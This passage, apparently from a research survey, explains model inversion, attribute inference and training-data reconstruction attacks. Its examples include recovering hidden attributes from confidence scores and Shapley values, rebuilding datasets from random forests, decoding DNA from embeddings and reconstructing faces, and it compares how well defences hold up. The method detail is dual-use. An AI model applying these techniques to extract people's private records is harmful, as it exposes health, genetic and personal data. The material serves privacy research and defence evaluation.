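Good data is easiest to find for ordinary facts such as age, sex and marital status, because governments publish so much of it. Jayaraman and Evans built both their datasets from public files, one with 925,128 hospital records and the other with about 1.7 million census records. A real attacker interested in those populations would have no reason to use only 50 records. An attacker is more likely to lack data about a rare genetic marker, or about an ordinary fact in an unusual setting. For example, no public table is likely to show how marital status relates to what one company's customers buy, but the company's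 model might have learned it.

An attacker may also lack the person's other attributes, which imputation needs. *DIKAIOS* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022) describes earlier attacks as similar to imputation because they start from a record with one missing value. Its own attack uses only the model's output for a person. The attacker collects outputs for other people whose race or sex is known, and trains an attack model to predict the attribute from the output. This can work even if the target model never used race or sex, because its predictions may still differ between the groups. Since this attacker has no other attributes to impute from, the fair baseline is a guess based on the prior. A model can reveal much more than that guess would and still add nothing for someone who already has the rest of the record.

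### Making imputation useless

Another way to answer the objection is to design a test in which imputation can't work. Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025), in *DeSIA*, do this for published statistics, such as census counts, rather than trained models. Before calculating the statistics, they replace everyone's value for the sensitive attribute with a random one. The other attributes then contain no clue to it, so imputation does no better than chance, and any success beyond chance must come from the statistics. Their attack had a true positive rate of 14% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

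A hospital could test its model in a similar way by replacing the marital status column with random values, retraining the model and attacking it. Random values don't help to predict readmission, so a model that learned only general patterns would make little use of them. If an attacker could still recover them, that would be evidence that the model had memorised records. But randomising the column also removes any real link between marital status and readmission, so the test couldn't detect whether a model reveals that link to an attacker who didn't already know about it.

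## Can every attribute of a record be recovered at once?

An attacker can sometimes recover every attribute of a record at once, but usually needs much more than one prediction. Record reconstruction solves for all the unknown attributes together, such as marital status, postcode and diagnosis.

Recovering every attribute of a record is harder when the record comes from the training data than when someone has just submitted it to the model. If a hospital enters a new patient's details into its model, the attacker can work from outputs that the model calculates directly from those details. To recover patient 6's row from the trained model, the attacker has to rely on whatever traces the row left during training.

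### Turning outputs into equations

Submitted inputs are the simpler case. Suppose the hospital has two linear models that both use a new patient's age, $a$, and number of medicines, $b$. One predicts days in hospital and the other predicts follow-up visits:

$$\text{days} = 2 + 0.1a + 0.5b \qquad\qquad \text{visits} = 1 + 0.05a - 0.2b$$

The attacker knows both formulas and sees predictions of 10 days and 3.2 visits. Ten days fits a 60-year-old on four medicines, a 70-year-old on two, or a 50-year-old on six. Of these, only the 60-year-old also fits 3.2 visits.

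To solve this directly, the attacker subtracts the constants, which leaves $0.1a + 0.5b = 8$ and $0.05a - 0.2b = 2.2$. Doubling the second equation and subtracting it from the first gives $0.9b = 3.6$, so $b$ is 4 and $a$ is 60.

Each additional output gives the attacker another equation, and in general the attacker needs as many equations as there are unknowns. An output that can be calculated from the others doesn't help. For example, if the second model always predicted half as many visits as days, it wouldn't rule out any of the three patients.

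### Companies that share a model

An attacker can easily get the formulas in vertical federated learning, where organisations hold different attributes of the same people and train a joint model without showing each other their data. *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that knows a credit card applicant's age and income, and a financial technology company that knows the applicant's deposit and how often they shop online.

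Encryption can hide every intermediate step of the calculation, but the bank still receives the finished model and the confidence scores for each applicant. It also knows its own two columns, so only the company's columns are unknown.

Confidence scores need one extra step. The model (here a logistic regression) computes a linear score $z_k$ for each label, then converts these into confidence scores $v_k$ that add up to 1. The bank can't recover the linear scores themselves, but it can recover the differences between them:

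$$\ln v_k - \ln v_j = z_k - z_j$$

A model with $c$ labels therefore gives the bank $c - 1$ equations. In Luo and colleagues' example there are three labels, and a 25-year-old applicant with an income of 2,000 gets confidence scores of 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049. Write $D$ for the deposit and $S$ for the shopping frequency. After the bank fills in what it knows, two equations remain:

$$0.0003D + 0.01S = 2.434 \qquad\qquad -0.0002D + 0.03S = -1.511$$

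The solution is a deposit of about 8,012 and a shopping frequency of about 3.05. The true values are 8,000 and 3, and the errors come from rounding. If the confidence scores had only two decimal places, the same calculation would give about 8,218 and 2.1.

Exact recovery requires at least as many equations as unknown attributes, which is a strict limit for most models. The last column of the table below shows this limit for the four public datasets that Luo and colleagues used.

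| Dataset | Attributes | Labels | Most attributes the bank could solve for exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Credit card | 23 | 2 | 1 |
| Drive diagnosis | 48 | 11 | 10 |
| News popularity | 59 | 5 | 4 |

A yes-or-no model like the hospital's gives a single equation, so an attacker could solve for one missing attribute but not two. When there are fewer equations than missing attributes, infinitely many answers fit. Luo and colleagues use the one with the smallest overall size as an estimate.

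Decision trees return a label and no useful confidence score, so the bank rules out paths through the tree instead. In another of Luo and colleagues' examples, a tree has five paths. The applicant's age and income rule out three of them, and the predicted label rules out one more. The remaining path requires a deposit above 5,000, so the bank learns that the deposit exceeds that amount but not its exact value.

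For neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees, the bank needs predictions about many applicants:

1. The bank builds a second neural network, the generator, which takes an applicant's known attributes and some random numbers and guesses the missing attributes.
2. It runs the completed record through the shared model.
3. It compares the resulting confidence scores with the real ones, and adjusts the generator to shrink the difference.
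4. It repeats this with all the predictions it has collected, perhaps over weeks.

A random forest doesn't allow the adjustment in step 3, so the bank first trains a neural network to imitate the forest.

A guess that reproduces the right scores can still be wrong, because different applicants can get the same scores. Luo and colleagues found that predictions leak most when the model has many labels or when the two organisations' attributes are strongly correlated. The doctor's usual objection to correlations, that ordinary statistics could have made the same inference, doesn't apply here, because imputation needs some complete records to learn from and the bank has none. The shared model gives the bank information about the link between income and deposits that it couldn't get from its own data.

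The survey *Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) lists further attacks of this kind. One recovers yes-or-no attributes from the intermediate numbers a partner sends, provided the partner's part of the model has a single layer. Attackers with only black-box access typically need some prior knowledge of the partner's data or model.

### Reading an input from its explanation

An explanation can give an attacker one number for every attribute, which removes the shortage of equations. Many services explain predictions with Shapley values, which say how much each attribute contributed. The calculation starts from a reference record and switches its attributes to the person's own values one at a time. An attribute's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that attribute switches, over every possible order:

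$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big(f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ attributes, and $x_S$ is a record with the person's values for the attributes in $S$ and the reference values for the rest. In a linear model, switching an attribute always changes the prediction by the same amount, whatever the order. The formula shrinks to

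$$s_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - x_i^0)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the attribute's coefficient and $x_i^0$ its reference value. Anyone who knows those two numbers can work backwards to $x_i$.

Suppose a linear model predicts the cost of a hospital stay, and the reference patient is 50, married and not diabetic. The explanation for a new patient contains three numbers.

| Attribute | Coefficient | Reference value | Shapley value | Recovered value |
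|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 20 | 50 | +200 | 50 + 200/20 = 60 |
| Diabetes (1 = yes) | 300 | 0 | +300 | 0 + 300/300 = 1 |
| Married (1 = yes) | −150 | 1 | +150 | 1 + 150/(−150) = 0 |

The patient is 60, diabetic and unmarried. The same arithmetic works on every row, so age and marital status are as exposed as the diagnosis.

Toma proves in *AIモデルの説明可能性 Shapley値からの属性推定リスクの評価とその対策*, a Japanese study of this risk, that the attacker doesn't need the coefficients. The attacker submits their own records, collects the explanations, and fits a linear regression that predicts the attributes from the Shapley values. With $n$ attributes, $n + 1$ records are enough for zero error. In a small test with four attributes, five records gave perfect recovery. The proof omits the condition that every coefficient must be nonzero. If the model ignores marital status, for example, that attribute's Shapley value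 is zero for everyone and reveals nothing.

The attacker also has to choose a suitable method. In the same small test, an attacker who used a decision tree against the linear model had an average error of 1.00, compared with 0.00 for linear regression. *SoK*, the 2026 survey of attacks on explainable AI, also points out that exact recovery assumes exact Shapley values, while commercial services generally return approximations.

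The original attack, which Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) described in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, did not need a linear model. They trained an attack model on explanations of the attacker's own records, then applied it to another customer's explanation. They also designed a version for an attacker with no such data. According to the 2026 survey, they demonstrated the attack on Google, Microsoft and IBM services, and recovered attributes more reliably when the target model relied on them more. Different inputs can produce the same Shapley values, so recovery isn't always unique.

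Toma tested four kinds of nonlinear model on census, bank marketing and credit card data. An attacker with 100 records of their own guessed 65% of attribute values correctly on average, and an attacker with 1,600 guessed 77% correctly. A numerical guess counted as correct if it was close enough to the true value. *Evaluation of Feature Inference Risk from Explainable AI metrics*, by Toma and Kikuchi, extended the comparison to LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it. Toma's averages for LIME were 62% with 100 records and 83% with 1,600.

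Those averages are hard to interpret without a strong baseline. Toma compared the attacks with values drawn at random from the attacker's own data, a weaker baseline than always guessing the most common value. If 90% of people share a value in a yes-or-no column, random draws are right 82% of the time, while always guessing the most common value is right 90% of the time.

The attacker also needs the explanation of a prediction about someone else. A hospital wouldn't normally send a stranger a patient's Shapley values, but the patient might share the report, or someone might steal it. The report can contain almost the whole record, even if it looks like harmless commentary on a prediction.

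### Recovering DNA from an embedding

Organisations sometimes share embeddings instead of raw data. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent an input, such as a passage of text or a stretch of DNA. It has to preserve a lot of information about the input to be useful, even though the numbers may look meaningless.

*How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer, 2026) tested embeddings from three DNA models. Each model produces a list of numbers for every small piece of a sequence, and the institution shares only the average of these lists. Averaging removes the explicit order of the pieces, but each list reflects the sequence around its piece, so some information about order survives.

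The attacker trains a decoder, a neural network that turns embeddings back into DNA, on millions of short sequences from the public human reference genome. The researchers scored its output by similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls with each wrong, missing or extra letter. Random guessing scored between 0.34 and 0.44.

They also tested whether the recovered DNA could identify someone among 1,000 people whose genomes the attacker already had. The last two columns show how many 25-letter stretches the attacker needed for 99% accuracy, using places in the genome where people commonly differ.

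| DNA model | Similarity, 10 letters | Similarity, 100 letters | Stretches needed, positions known | Stretches needed, positions unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 32 | 64 |
| Nucleotide Transformer v2 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 32 | 128 |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 256 | not reached |

The 10-letter results partly reflect the small number of possible sequences, since the decoder's training data included about 86% of them. Such coverage can't explain Evo 2's near-perfect score at 15 letters, where the training data included less than 0.1% of possible sequences. Its score stayed above 0.9 up to 50 letters.

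The identification test favors the attacker, because the target is always among the 1,000 people and the attacker already has the target's DNA. The attacker gains the link between a person and an embedding, along with anything stored with the embedding, such as a diagnosis. When the stretches of DNA came from random places in the genome, the attacker needed 512 of them for the first two models and 4,096 for DNABERT-2, even with known positions. Kreuer and colleagues note that the studies they cite describe research methods, not services known to release patients' embeddings.

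Text embeddings raise the same question of whether different inputs always produce different numbers. If two sentences had the same embedding, no attacker could tell which one produced it. Kreuer and colleagues cite recent work on when the representations inside transformers, the networks behind most language models, are unique to each input. They found no identical embeddings among 2,000 sampled DNA sequences, each 100 letters long. Uniqueness makes exact recovery possible in principle, but an attacker still needs a practical way to find the input.

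### Recovering the last missing training record

To recover training records, the attacker has to work from the finished model. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* starts with the extreme case where the attacker knows every training record except one. It analyses linear, logistic and ridge regression, and the ordinary linear case shows why the missing record can be so vulnerable to reconstruction.

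Least squares chooses coefficients so that the model's errors on its training records add up to zero. The errors also add up to zero after multiplying each one by that person's age, or by any other attribute in the model. The attacker can calculate these sums for all the known records, and the missing record has to cancel them out. If $r_j$ is the error on known record $j$, the missing person's value for attribute $i$ is

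$$x_i = \frac{\sum_j r_j\,x_{ji}}{\sum_j r_j}$$

Suppose the known errors add up to −2, and add up to −90 when each is multiplied by that patient's age. The missing patient's age is then −90/−2, or 45. The attacker repeats the division for every other column, then adds the missing error of 2 to the model's prediction to get the patient's outcome. The method fails only if the model fits the missing record perfectly, because the attacker would then be dividing zero by zero.

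Few real attackers know every record but one, and the paper calls this adversary unrealistic. Assuming such an attacker is still useful because a defence that stops it will also stop weaker ones.

An attacker who can watch the training needs less. In some forms of joint training, participants send gradients, which measure how each record would change the model's parameters. Wen and colleagues describe Deep-Leakage, an attack that starts with an invented record and adjusts it until its gradient matches the one sent. They also describe Updates-Leak, which compares a model's outputs before and after an update to reconstruct the records used in that update.

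### Rebuilding a dataset from a random forest

In *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024) used white-box access to random forests to try to recover every training record without already knowing any of them. Popular software stores how many training records of each class passed through each branch of each tree. Fredrikson and colleagues had used similar counts from a single tree to infer one attribute. Ferry and colleagues combined the counts from all the trees to recover the whole dataset.

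For example, suppose a forest of two trees was trained on three patients, with three yes-or-no attributes. The first tree splits patients by whether they are over 60, then splits those over 60 by whether they are married. Its counts show one patient over 60 and married, one over 60 and unmarried, and one aged 60 or under. The second tree splits patients by whether they have diabetes, then splits those without it by whether they are married. Its counts show one patient with diabetes and two married patients without it.

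| Patient | Over 60 | Married | Diabetes | What the second tree adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | ? | no diabetes |
| B | yes | no | ? | diabetes |
| C | no | ? | ? | married, no diabetes |

Patient B is unmarried, so B can't be one of the two married patients without diabetes and must be the diabetic one. A and C must therefore both be married and free of diabetes. The two trees together allow only this dataset, though neither was enough alone.

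With more records and trees, nobody could do this by hand. Ferry and colleagues wrote the problem as a set of constraints and gave it to a general-purpose solver. Each record must end up in one leaf, or endpoint, of every tree. Its attributes must satisfy every test on the path to that leaf, and the number of records in each leaf must match the stored count. They proved that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, but the solver handled most of their cases.

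The experiments used three datasets, each converted into yes-or-no attributes, and every forest was trained on 100 randomly chosen records. The times are averages for forests with 100 trees, no depth limit and no resampling.

| Dataset | People available | Yes-or-no attributes | Reconstruction error | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal records) | 7,206 | 15 | 0% | 101 seconds |
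| Adult (census) | 48,842 | 20 | 0% | 196 seconds |
| Credit card default | 29,986 | 22 | 0% | 165 seconds |

The solver recovered every attribute of all 100 people in minutes. Shallower forests gave higher errors because they contain fewer counts. Some also took longer to solve. Credit card forests with a maximum depth of four took 100 minutes on average, and the solver found no answer in two of five runs.

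The word "completely" in the title applies only to forests trained without resampling, and many libraries resample by default. Resampling, also called bagging, trains each tree on records drawn at random with replacement from the original set. In a set of 100 records, each tree misses about 37% of them and uses others two or more times. A count of three might then mean three patients or one patient drawn three times.

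The solver handles this by searching for the dataset whose pattern of repeats is most likely. It still recovered most of the data, but the error stopped falling after a certain number of trees. The solver also ran out of time more often. For the largest credit card forests, it found no answer in four of five runs, and the researchers left failed runs out of their averages.

A training set of 100 people is small, but Ferry and colleagues report very low errors on considerably larger ones. They also report that solving time grows roughly with the square of the number of records. The attack can't recover exact values for numeric attributes such as age, because the trees only compare them with certain thresholds. It can only place a person's age between two thresholds.

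These forests did not use differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what is released. A differentially private forest could publish counts with random noise added, so a stored count of three might stand for a true count of two or five. The constraints as written would then be wrong. Ferry and colleagues suggest that the solver could treat the noise as another unknown and look for the most likely combination of noise and data. Resampling already provides a weak form of differential privacy, which is consistent with the protection they observed.

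Knowing some columns makes the others easier to recover, so non-sensitive attributes can help an attacker who wants the whole record. They aren't necessary, though, because the forest attack starts with only the list of attributes and their possible values, and no information about any individual.

Treating an attribute as sensitive to prevent discrimination can help an attacker recover it. *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on only the sensitive column of the training data, which uses the fact that the model's owner made it fair with respect to that column. Suppose a lender's model must approve men and women at nearly equal rates. If an attacker's first guesses about sex imply that the model approved 60% of men and 40% of women, some of the guesses must be wrong. A solver then changes as few guesses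 as possible, starting with the least confident, until the implied rates are close enough. These corrections can make the recovered column more accurate.

### What a low average error can hide

An error of zero means every value is right. A higher error is harder to interpret because it depends on how researchers count errors. Suppose an attacker "reconstructs" the records of the hospital's ten original patients by returning the same row ten times: 60+, female, postcode 4401, married, no diagnosis. Each value is the most common for its attribute, or tied for most common. The attacker gets 26 of the 50 values right without recovering anyone's record.

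Converting the table into yes-or-no columns, as in the forest experiments, makes the result look better still. The five columns become 15, one for each age group, sex, postcode, marital status and diagnosis. Each wrong guess produces two wrong entries, one in the column for the true value and one in the column for the guessed value. The error falls from 24 out of 50, or 48%, to 48 out of 150, or 32%, although the guesses are the same.

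A low average error can hide a failure to recover rare values. If 10 of 1,000 patients have a rare disease, an attacker who recovers 19 other columns perfectly and writes "no disease" for everyone has an error of only 0.05% but has found none of the patients with the disease. The DNA results have a similar weakness, because most short stretches of DNA are the same in everyone. Kreuer and colleagues warn that high similarity is therefore limited evidence that a decoder recovers the variants that distinguish one person from another, and they didn't measure how often it recovered those variants at individual positions.

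A mediocre average can also hide a serious leak. Reconstructions from DNABERT-2's embeddings scored only slightly above random guessing on similarity, yet with enough stretches at known positions they could be used to identify almost everyone. The 2026 survey notes that an average error across columns can hide the exact recovery of one sensitive attribute, and it recommends reporting success for each attribute separately, with special attention to sensitive ones. Since people disagree about which attributes are sensitive, a table covering every column, with recall for each column's rare values, would be more useful.

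Wen and colleagues studied how to measure image reconstruction. They assessed both individual reconstructions and the whole set, using criteria that include precision and diversity. An attacker who returned one typical patient ten times would score poorly on diversity, because a training set contains many different people.

They also analyse attacks by how strongly the model memorised each record. For a record $x_i$ with true label $y_i$, memorisation is

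$$\Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \text{ after training with it}] - \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \text{ after training without it}]$$

If models trained with patient 6's record predict his readmission 95% of the time, and models trained without it 60% of the time, his memorisation score is 0.35. The score helps separate what a model retained about him from what it learned about patients in general. But it is about his outcome, so it doesn't show which of his attributes an attacker could recover.

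For images, even a count of wrong values can mislead, because a face with many wrong pixels may still be recognisable, and a good score may come mostly from reconstructing the background. Wen and colleagues therefore also ask a large language model, in place of human judges, to compare the best reconstructions with the originals.

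## What do attacks that reconstruct faces show?

Face reconstruction attacks show that an attacker who knows only a person's name can use a model to learn what that person looks like. They are much weaker evidence that the model stored photographs of that person, and researchers disagree about how often the reconstructed faces are good likenesses.

A face classifier takes the pixels of a photograph and returns the name of a person it was trained to recognise. Its input has no column for hair colour or age that anyone could mark as sensitive. Hair, age, glasses and pose are spread across thousands of pixels, so an attacker who reconstructs a face recovers them all at once.

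Attacks that reconstruct faces are a form of class reconstruction. Because each class is a single person, there is mostly no distinction between a general pattern and one person's data, though that distinction matters a great deal for tabular data.

### Starting from a blank image

The photographs that Fredrikson and colleagues attacked in 2015 had 10,304 pixels each. Instead of trying every combination of values, their attack changes a picture little by little:

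1. Start with an image whose pixels are all zero.
2. Calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's confidence in the chosen name. These numbers form the gradient.
3. Adjust all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the confidence.
4. Repeat until the confidence is high enough or stops improving.

In symbols, each step is

$$x_{i} = x_{i-1} - \lambda \nabla c(x_{i-1}), \qquad c(x) = 1 - f_y(x)$$

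where $f_y(x)$ is the model's confidence that image $x$ shows person $y$, and $\lambda$ is the step size.

The researchers trained three neural networks on black-and-white photographs of 40 people. They then showed each reconstructed face to online workers, who had to pick the person out of five photographs or say that the person wasn't there. The photographs of the target were not in the training data, so workers couldn't just match a reconstruction to a training image. For the simplest network, 75% of the answers were correct, and workers identified up to 87% of the people who were in the line-up. Random guessing would have been correct less than 20% of the time.

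Attacks on the two more complex networks produced blurrier faces, although these networks recognised people more accurately. They were also slower to attack. With black-box access, the attacker has to estimate the gradient from about 20,000 queries per step. The whole attack took about a minute on the simplest network but would have taken 50 to 80 days on the others. Rounding the confidence scores to the nearest 0.05 prevented the black-box attack from producing a recognisable face, though the researchers didn't test an attack adapted to the rounding.

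The 2015 attack fails almost completely against modern deep networks. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) tested it on three of them and found an accuracy of 0% each time. The attack produced meaningless patterns, which the networks still assigned to the right person. A face classifier only has to tell faces apart, so its training does little to make it reject images that aren't faces. The attack adjusts an image to raise the classifier's confidence, and ends up at one of the many meaningless patterns that score highly.

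### Searching only among realistic faces

Zhang and colleagues' solution, generative model inversion, restricts the search to images that look like faces. It has two stages.

In the first stage, the attacker trains an image generator on public photographs of other people. The generator turns a list of random numbers, $z$, into a picture. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these pictures from real photographs, and the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator scores as real. The attacker also rewards the generator for making faces that the target model responds to differently, because a search can't make progress if the model responds to every face in the same way.

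In the second stage, the attacker leaves the generator alone and searches for the best $z$:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_z \; \underbrace{-D(G(z))}_{\text{realism}} \; \underbrace{-\;\lambda \log C_y(G(z))}_{\text{identity}}$$

Here $G(z)$ is the generated picture, $D$ is the discriminator's score for how real it looks, and $C_y$ is the probability the target model gives to person $y$. The weight $\lambda$ was 100 in the experiments. Three invented pictures show what each term does when the attacker wants the face of a woman called Anna.

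| Picture | Realism score $D$ | Probability of "Anna" | Total to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear face of a stranger | 5 | 0.01 | 455.5 |
| Clear face resembling Anna | 4 | 0.90 | 6.5 |
| Meaningless pattern | −20 | 0.99 | 21.0 |

The 2015 attack would choose the pattern, which has the highest probability. The realism term makes the second picture win.

The attacker needs white-box access to follow the gradient from the target model's output back through the generator to $z$. Zhang and colleagues ran the search from five random starting points, taking 1,500 steps from each, and kept the picture with the best identity score. The target networks were trained to recognise 1,000 celebrities, none of whom appeared in the public photographs. The researchers used a separate classifier to check whether each picture showed the right person.

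| Target network | 2015 attack | Generator without the target model | Generative model inversion | Right person in the judge's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0% | 0% | 28% | 53% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 44% | 72% |
| face.evoLVe | 0% | 0% | 46% | 76% |

Using the generator alone is equivalent to imputation for tables, since it uses the public data but not the target model. It scored 0%, so the information about identity came from the target model.

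Some attackers start with part of a photograph. Zhang and colleagues describe background pixels as non-sensitive and the covered face as sensitive, which matches the usual setup where the attacker knows the non-sensitive attributes. When a mask hid the centre of the face, the attack's accuracy rose to between 78% and 82%. But filling in the gap without the target model achieved 34%, so some of that accuracy came from the visible pixels.

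The attack doesn't need many public photographs. Cutting the number of people in them from 1,000 to 100 lowered accuracy by at most seven percentage points. Switching to a different collection of faces, many with sunglasses, lowered it by 21 to 30 points, but aligning and cropping the photographs recovered much of the loss.

### Why a better model can be easier to invert

Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem connecting a model's predictive power to its vulnerability. Write $x_s$ for the part of the input that the attacker wants and $x_n$ for the part the attacker knows. The predictive power of $x_s$ is how much it helps the model recognise person $y$, on average over that person's real data:

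$$U_f = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_f(y \mid x_s, x_n) - \log p_f(y \mid x_n)\big]$$

An ideal attacker combines the model with knowledge of how common each value of $x_s$ is, using Bayes' rule:

$$p_f(x_s \mid y, x_n) = \frac{p_f(y \mid x_s, x_n)\; p(x_s \mid x_n)}{p_f(y \mid x_n)}$$

The theorem measures how far this answer is from the truth with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule and averaging gives

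$$\text{divergence} = A - U_f$$

where $A$ is the same for every model. So if one model has more predictive power than another, the attacker's answer from it is closer to the truth.

Suppose two models each recognise only Anna and Ben, half of all people wear glasses, and Anna always does. The first model gives "Anna" a probability of 90% for a face with glasses and 10% for a face without, so the attacker concludes that Anna is 90% likely to wear glasses. The second model gives probabilities of 60% and 40%, so the attacker concludes that she is only 60% likely to wear them.

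This seems to contradict Yeom and colleagues' finding that overfitting increases the risk, because an overfitted model predicts new cases less well. Zhang and colleagues explain that the two results measure different things. Yeom and colleagues' attacker already knows the general patterns and tries to learn what is specific to the training records, whereas an attacker reconstructing faces tries to learn the pattern for a class.

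The theorem is about an ideal attacker, but real attackers can only search through the pictures their generator can make. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much real attackers can learn from them.

### Later attacks, and one that skips the face

Several later attacks improved the search. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ones. KEDMI (2021) uses the target model to help train the generator. The Plug & Play Attack (2022) uses a powerful ready-made generator, so the attacker doesn't have to train a new one for each target. IF-GMI (2024) adjusts the generator's intermediate layers as well as its input. There are also label-only versions, such as BREP-MI (2022), which tries slightly different faces and moves away from those that get another label.

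An attacker can infer someone's hair colour without reconstructing their face. *Class Attribute Inference Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that starts with public photographs of strangers and uses an image-editing model to make versions of each with black, blond, brown and grey hair. The attacker submits the four versions of each photograph to the target model and records which one gets the highest score for Anna, and by how much. Adding up these margins over 100 strangers reduces the effect of unintended changes from the editing, such as grey hair making a face look older.

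This black-box attack was right about 94% of the time for gender and for glasses, 84% for racial appearance and 82% for hair colour. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time for the first two and 25% for the others, and is a fair baseline because the researchers balanced the groups. But they also removed photographs in which someone's trait varied, which makes the task easier than it would be with people who dye their hair or wear glasses only for reading.

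Struppek and colleagues call all four traits, including hair colour and glasses, sensitive. Face reconstruction recovers such traits too. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the reconstructed face had the same trait as the real person.

| Trait | Generator without the target model | Generative model inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 64% | 78% |
| Bushy eyebrows | 65% | 76% |
| Glasses | 78% | 90% |
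| Male | 51% | 74% |
| Moustache | 70% | 88% |
| Young | 61% | 70% |

The researchers say they chose traits that were roughly balanced in the dataset, but that is hard to reconcile with the generator's 78% for glasses. Apart from luck, a generator that has no information about a person can't do better than always guessing the more common value, so at least about 78% of the people tested must have shared the same value. The result for "male" is more convincing because the generator alone did no better than a coin flip.

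### Who decides whether a face matches?

Most studies since Zhang and colleagues' have evaluated reconstructions with a separate classifier trained to recognise the same people from the same private photographs. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that this classifier assigns to the intended person.

Ho and colleagues argue that this judge often wrongly accepts reconstructions. They retested 27 combinations of attack, model and dataset, and asked Gemini 2.0, a language model that can also read images, whether each reconstruction showed the same person as four real photographs. For the Plug & Play Attack on a ResNet-18 network, the success rate was 91.4% according to the usual judge and 28.4% according to Gemini. The usual judge accepted 95% of the faces that Gemini accepted, but also 90% of those that Gemini rejected, so it barely distinguished between the two groups.

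When Ho and colleagues gave the judging network ordinary photographs of strangers with randomly assigned names, it accepted fewer than 1% of them, so it doesn't accept faces indiscriminately. It accepts failed reconstructions because the attacker has optimised each picture to fool one network, and a picture that fools one network often fools another with similar training. The failed reconstructions are a more polished version of the meaningless patterns from the 2015 attack.

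Gemini makes mistakes as well. Ho and colleagues had four people judge each of 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the faces that people accepted, but also 23% of those that people rejected. In a further comparison, the second figure was 15%. If these error rates also applied to the ResNet-18 attack, people would have recognised only about 8% to 17% of the faces. This estimate is rough because the 215 images came from ten setups and excluded the hardest cases.

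In the same comparison with human judgement, the usual judge accepted 44% of the faces people rejected. That error rate is serious, but much lower than the 90% measured against Gemini. The usual figures are clearly inflated, though by how much depends on whether they are checked against human judgement or Gemini.

The choice of judge can change which defence looks best. TL-DMI limits how much of a network learns from the private photographs, and RoLSS removes one of the network's internal connections. With the usual judge, the attack succeeded 34% of the time against TL-DMI and 43% against RoLSS. With Gemini as the judge, it succeeded 25% of the time against TL-DMI and 19% against RoLSS, which made RoLSS look stronger.

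### Do the defences survive a different attack?

A defence can also look effective because the attack was badly tuned. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) tested 13 ways of training a face classifier on two network designs and two celebrity datasets, FaceScrub and CelebA. They kept the Plug & Play Attack's generator and made two simple changes to its search.

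One change was to take steps ten times as large, which can keep the search from getting stuck on poor solutions. The other was to replace the formula that scores each picture. A common choice, cross-entropy, stops guiding the search as the model's confidence approaches 100%. Smith and colleagues also tried a version that aims slightly beyond 100%. If the target is about 105%, a gap of about 5 percentage points still guides the search when confidence reaches 100%.

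The table shows the original attack's success rate and the best rate among the original and its two modified versions, using the usual kind of judge and a ResNet-152 network.

| Training method | How it works | FaceScrub | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Ordinary training | 82.3% → 96.9% | 45.9% → 69.5% |
| MID | Penalises information about the photograph in the network's internal features | 39.1% → 59.0% | 47.4% → 78.1% |
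| BiDO | Weakens the link between photographs and internal features, and strengthens the link between features and names | 75.4% → 87.6% | 36.2% → 52.1% |
| TL-DMI | Starts with a publicly trained network and adjusts only its later layers | 15.1% → 45.9% | 28.1% → 51.3% |
| RoLSS | Removes a shortcut between layers to disrupt the attacker's gradient | 47.4% → 63.1% | 4.6% → 7.2% |
| RoLSS-SSF | Weakens that shortcut without removing it | 34.3% → 49.2% | 3.9% → 4.5% |
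| MIDRE | Erases random parts of the training photographs | 45.6% → 70.4% | 16.7% → 25.8% |
| Trap-MID | Plants a hidden pattern for each name to lure the attack away from the real face | 40.1% → 87.3% | 9.2% → 30.2% |
| Negative label smoothing | Makes the model overconfident, which disrupts the gradient | 10.5% → 69.2% | 34.0% → 35.9% |
| Anti-adversarial training | Teaches the model to rely on patterns that people can't see | 5.8% → 5.8% | 4.9% → 5.5% |
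| MixUp | Blends pairs of photographs and their labels | 48.8% → 90.6% | 25.6% → 66.8% |
| Adversarial training, mild | Trains on photographs altered to fool the model | 67.6% → 84.2% | 41.5% → 56.9% |
| Adversarial training, strong | Does the same with larger alterations | 43.0% → 63.2% | 26.6% → 36.4% |

Smith and colleagues included MixUp and adversarial training, which have other purposes, because developers often use them. *Robust Privacy* also tests a defence on faces, but its defence smooths the model's outputs.

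On FaceScrub, the modified attack succeeded more often against Trap-MID than the original attack did against a model with no defence. Negative label smoothing went from one of the strongest defences to a fairly weak one. The low CelebA figures for RoLSS and RoLSS-SSF are less impressive than they look, because those models correctly recognised only 54% and 43% of new photographs, compared with 85% for the undefended model.

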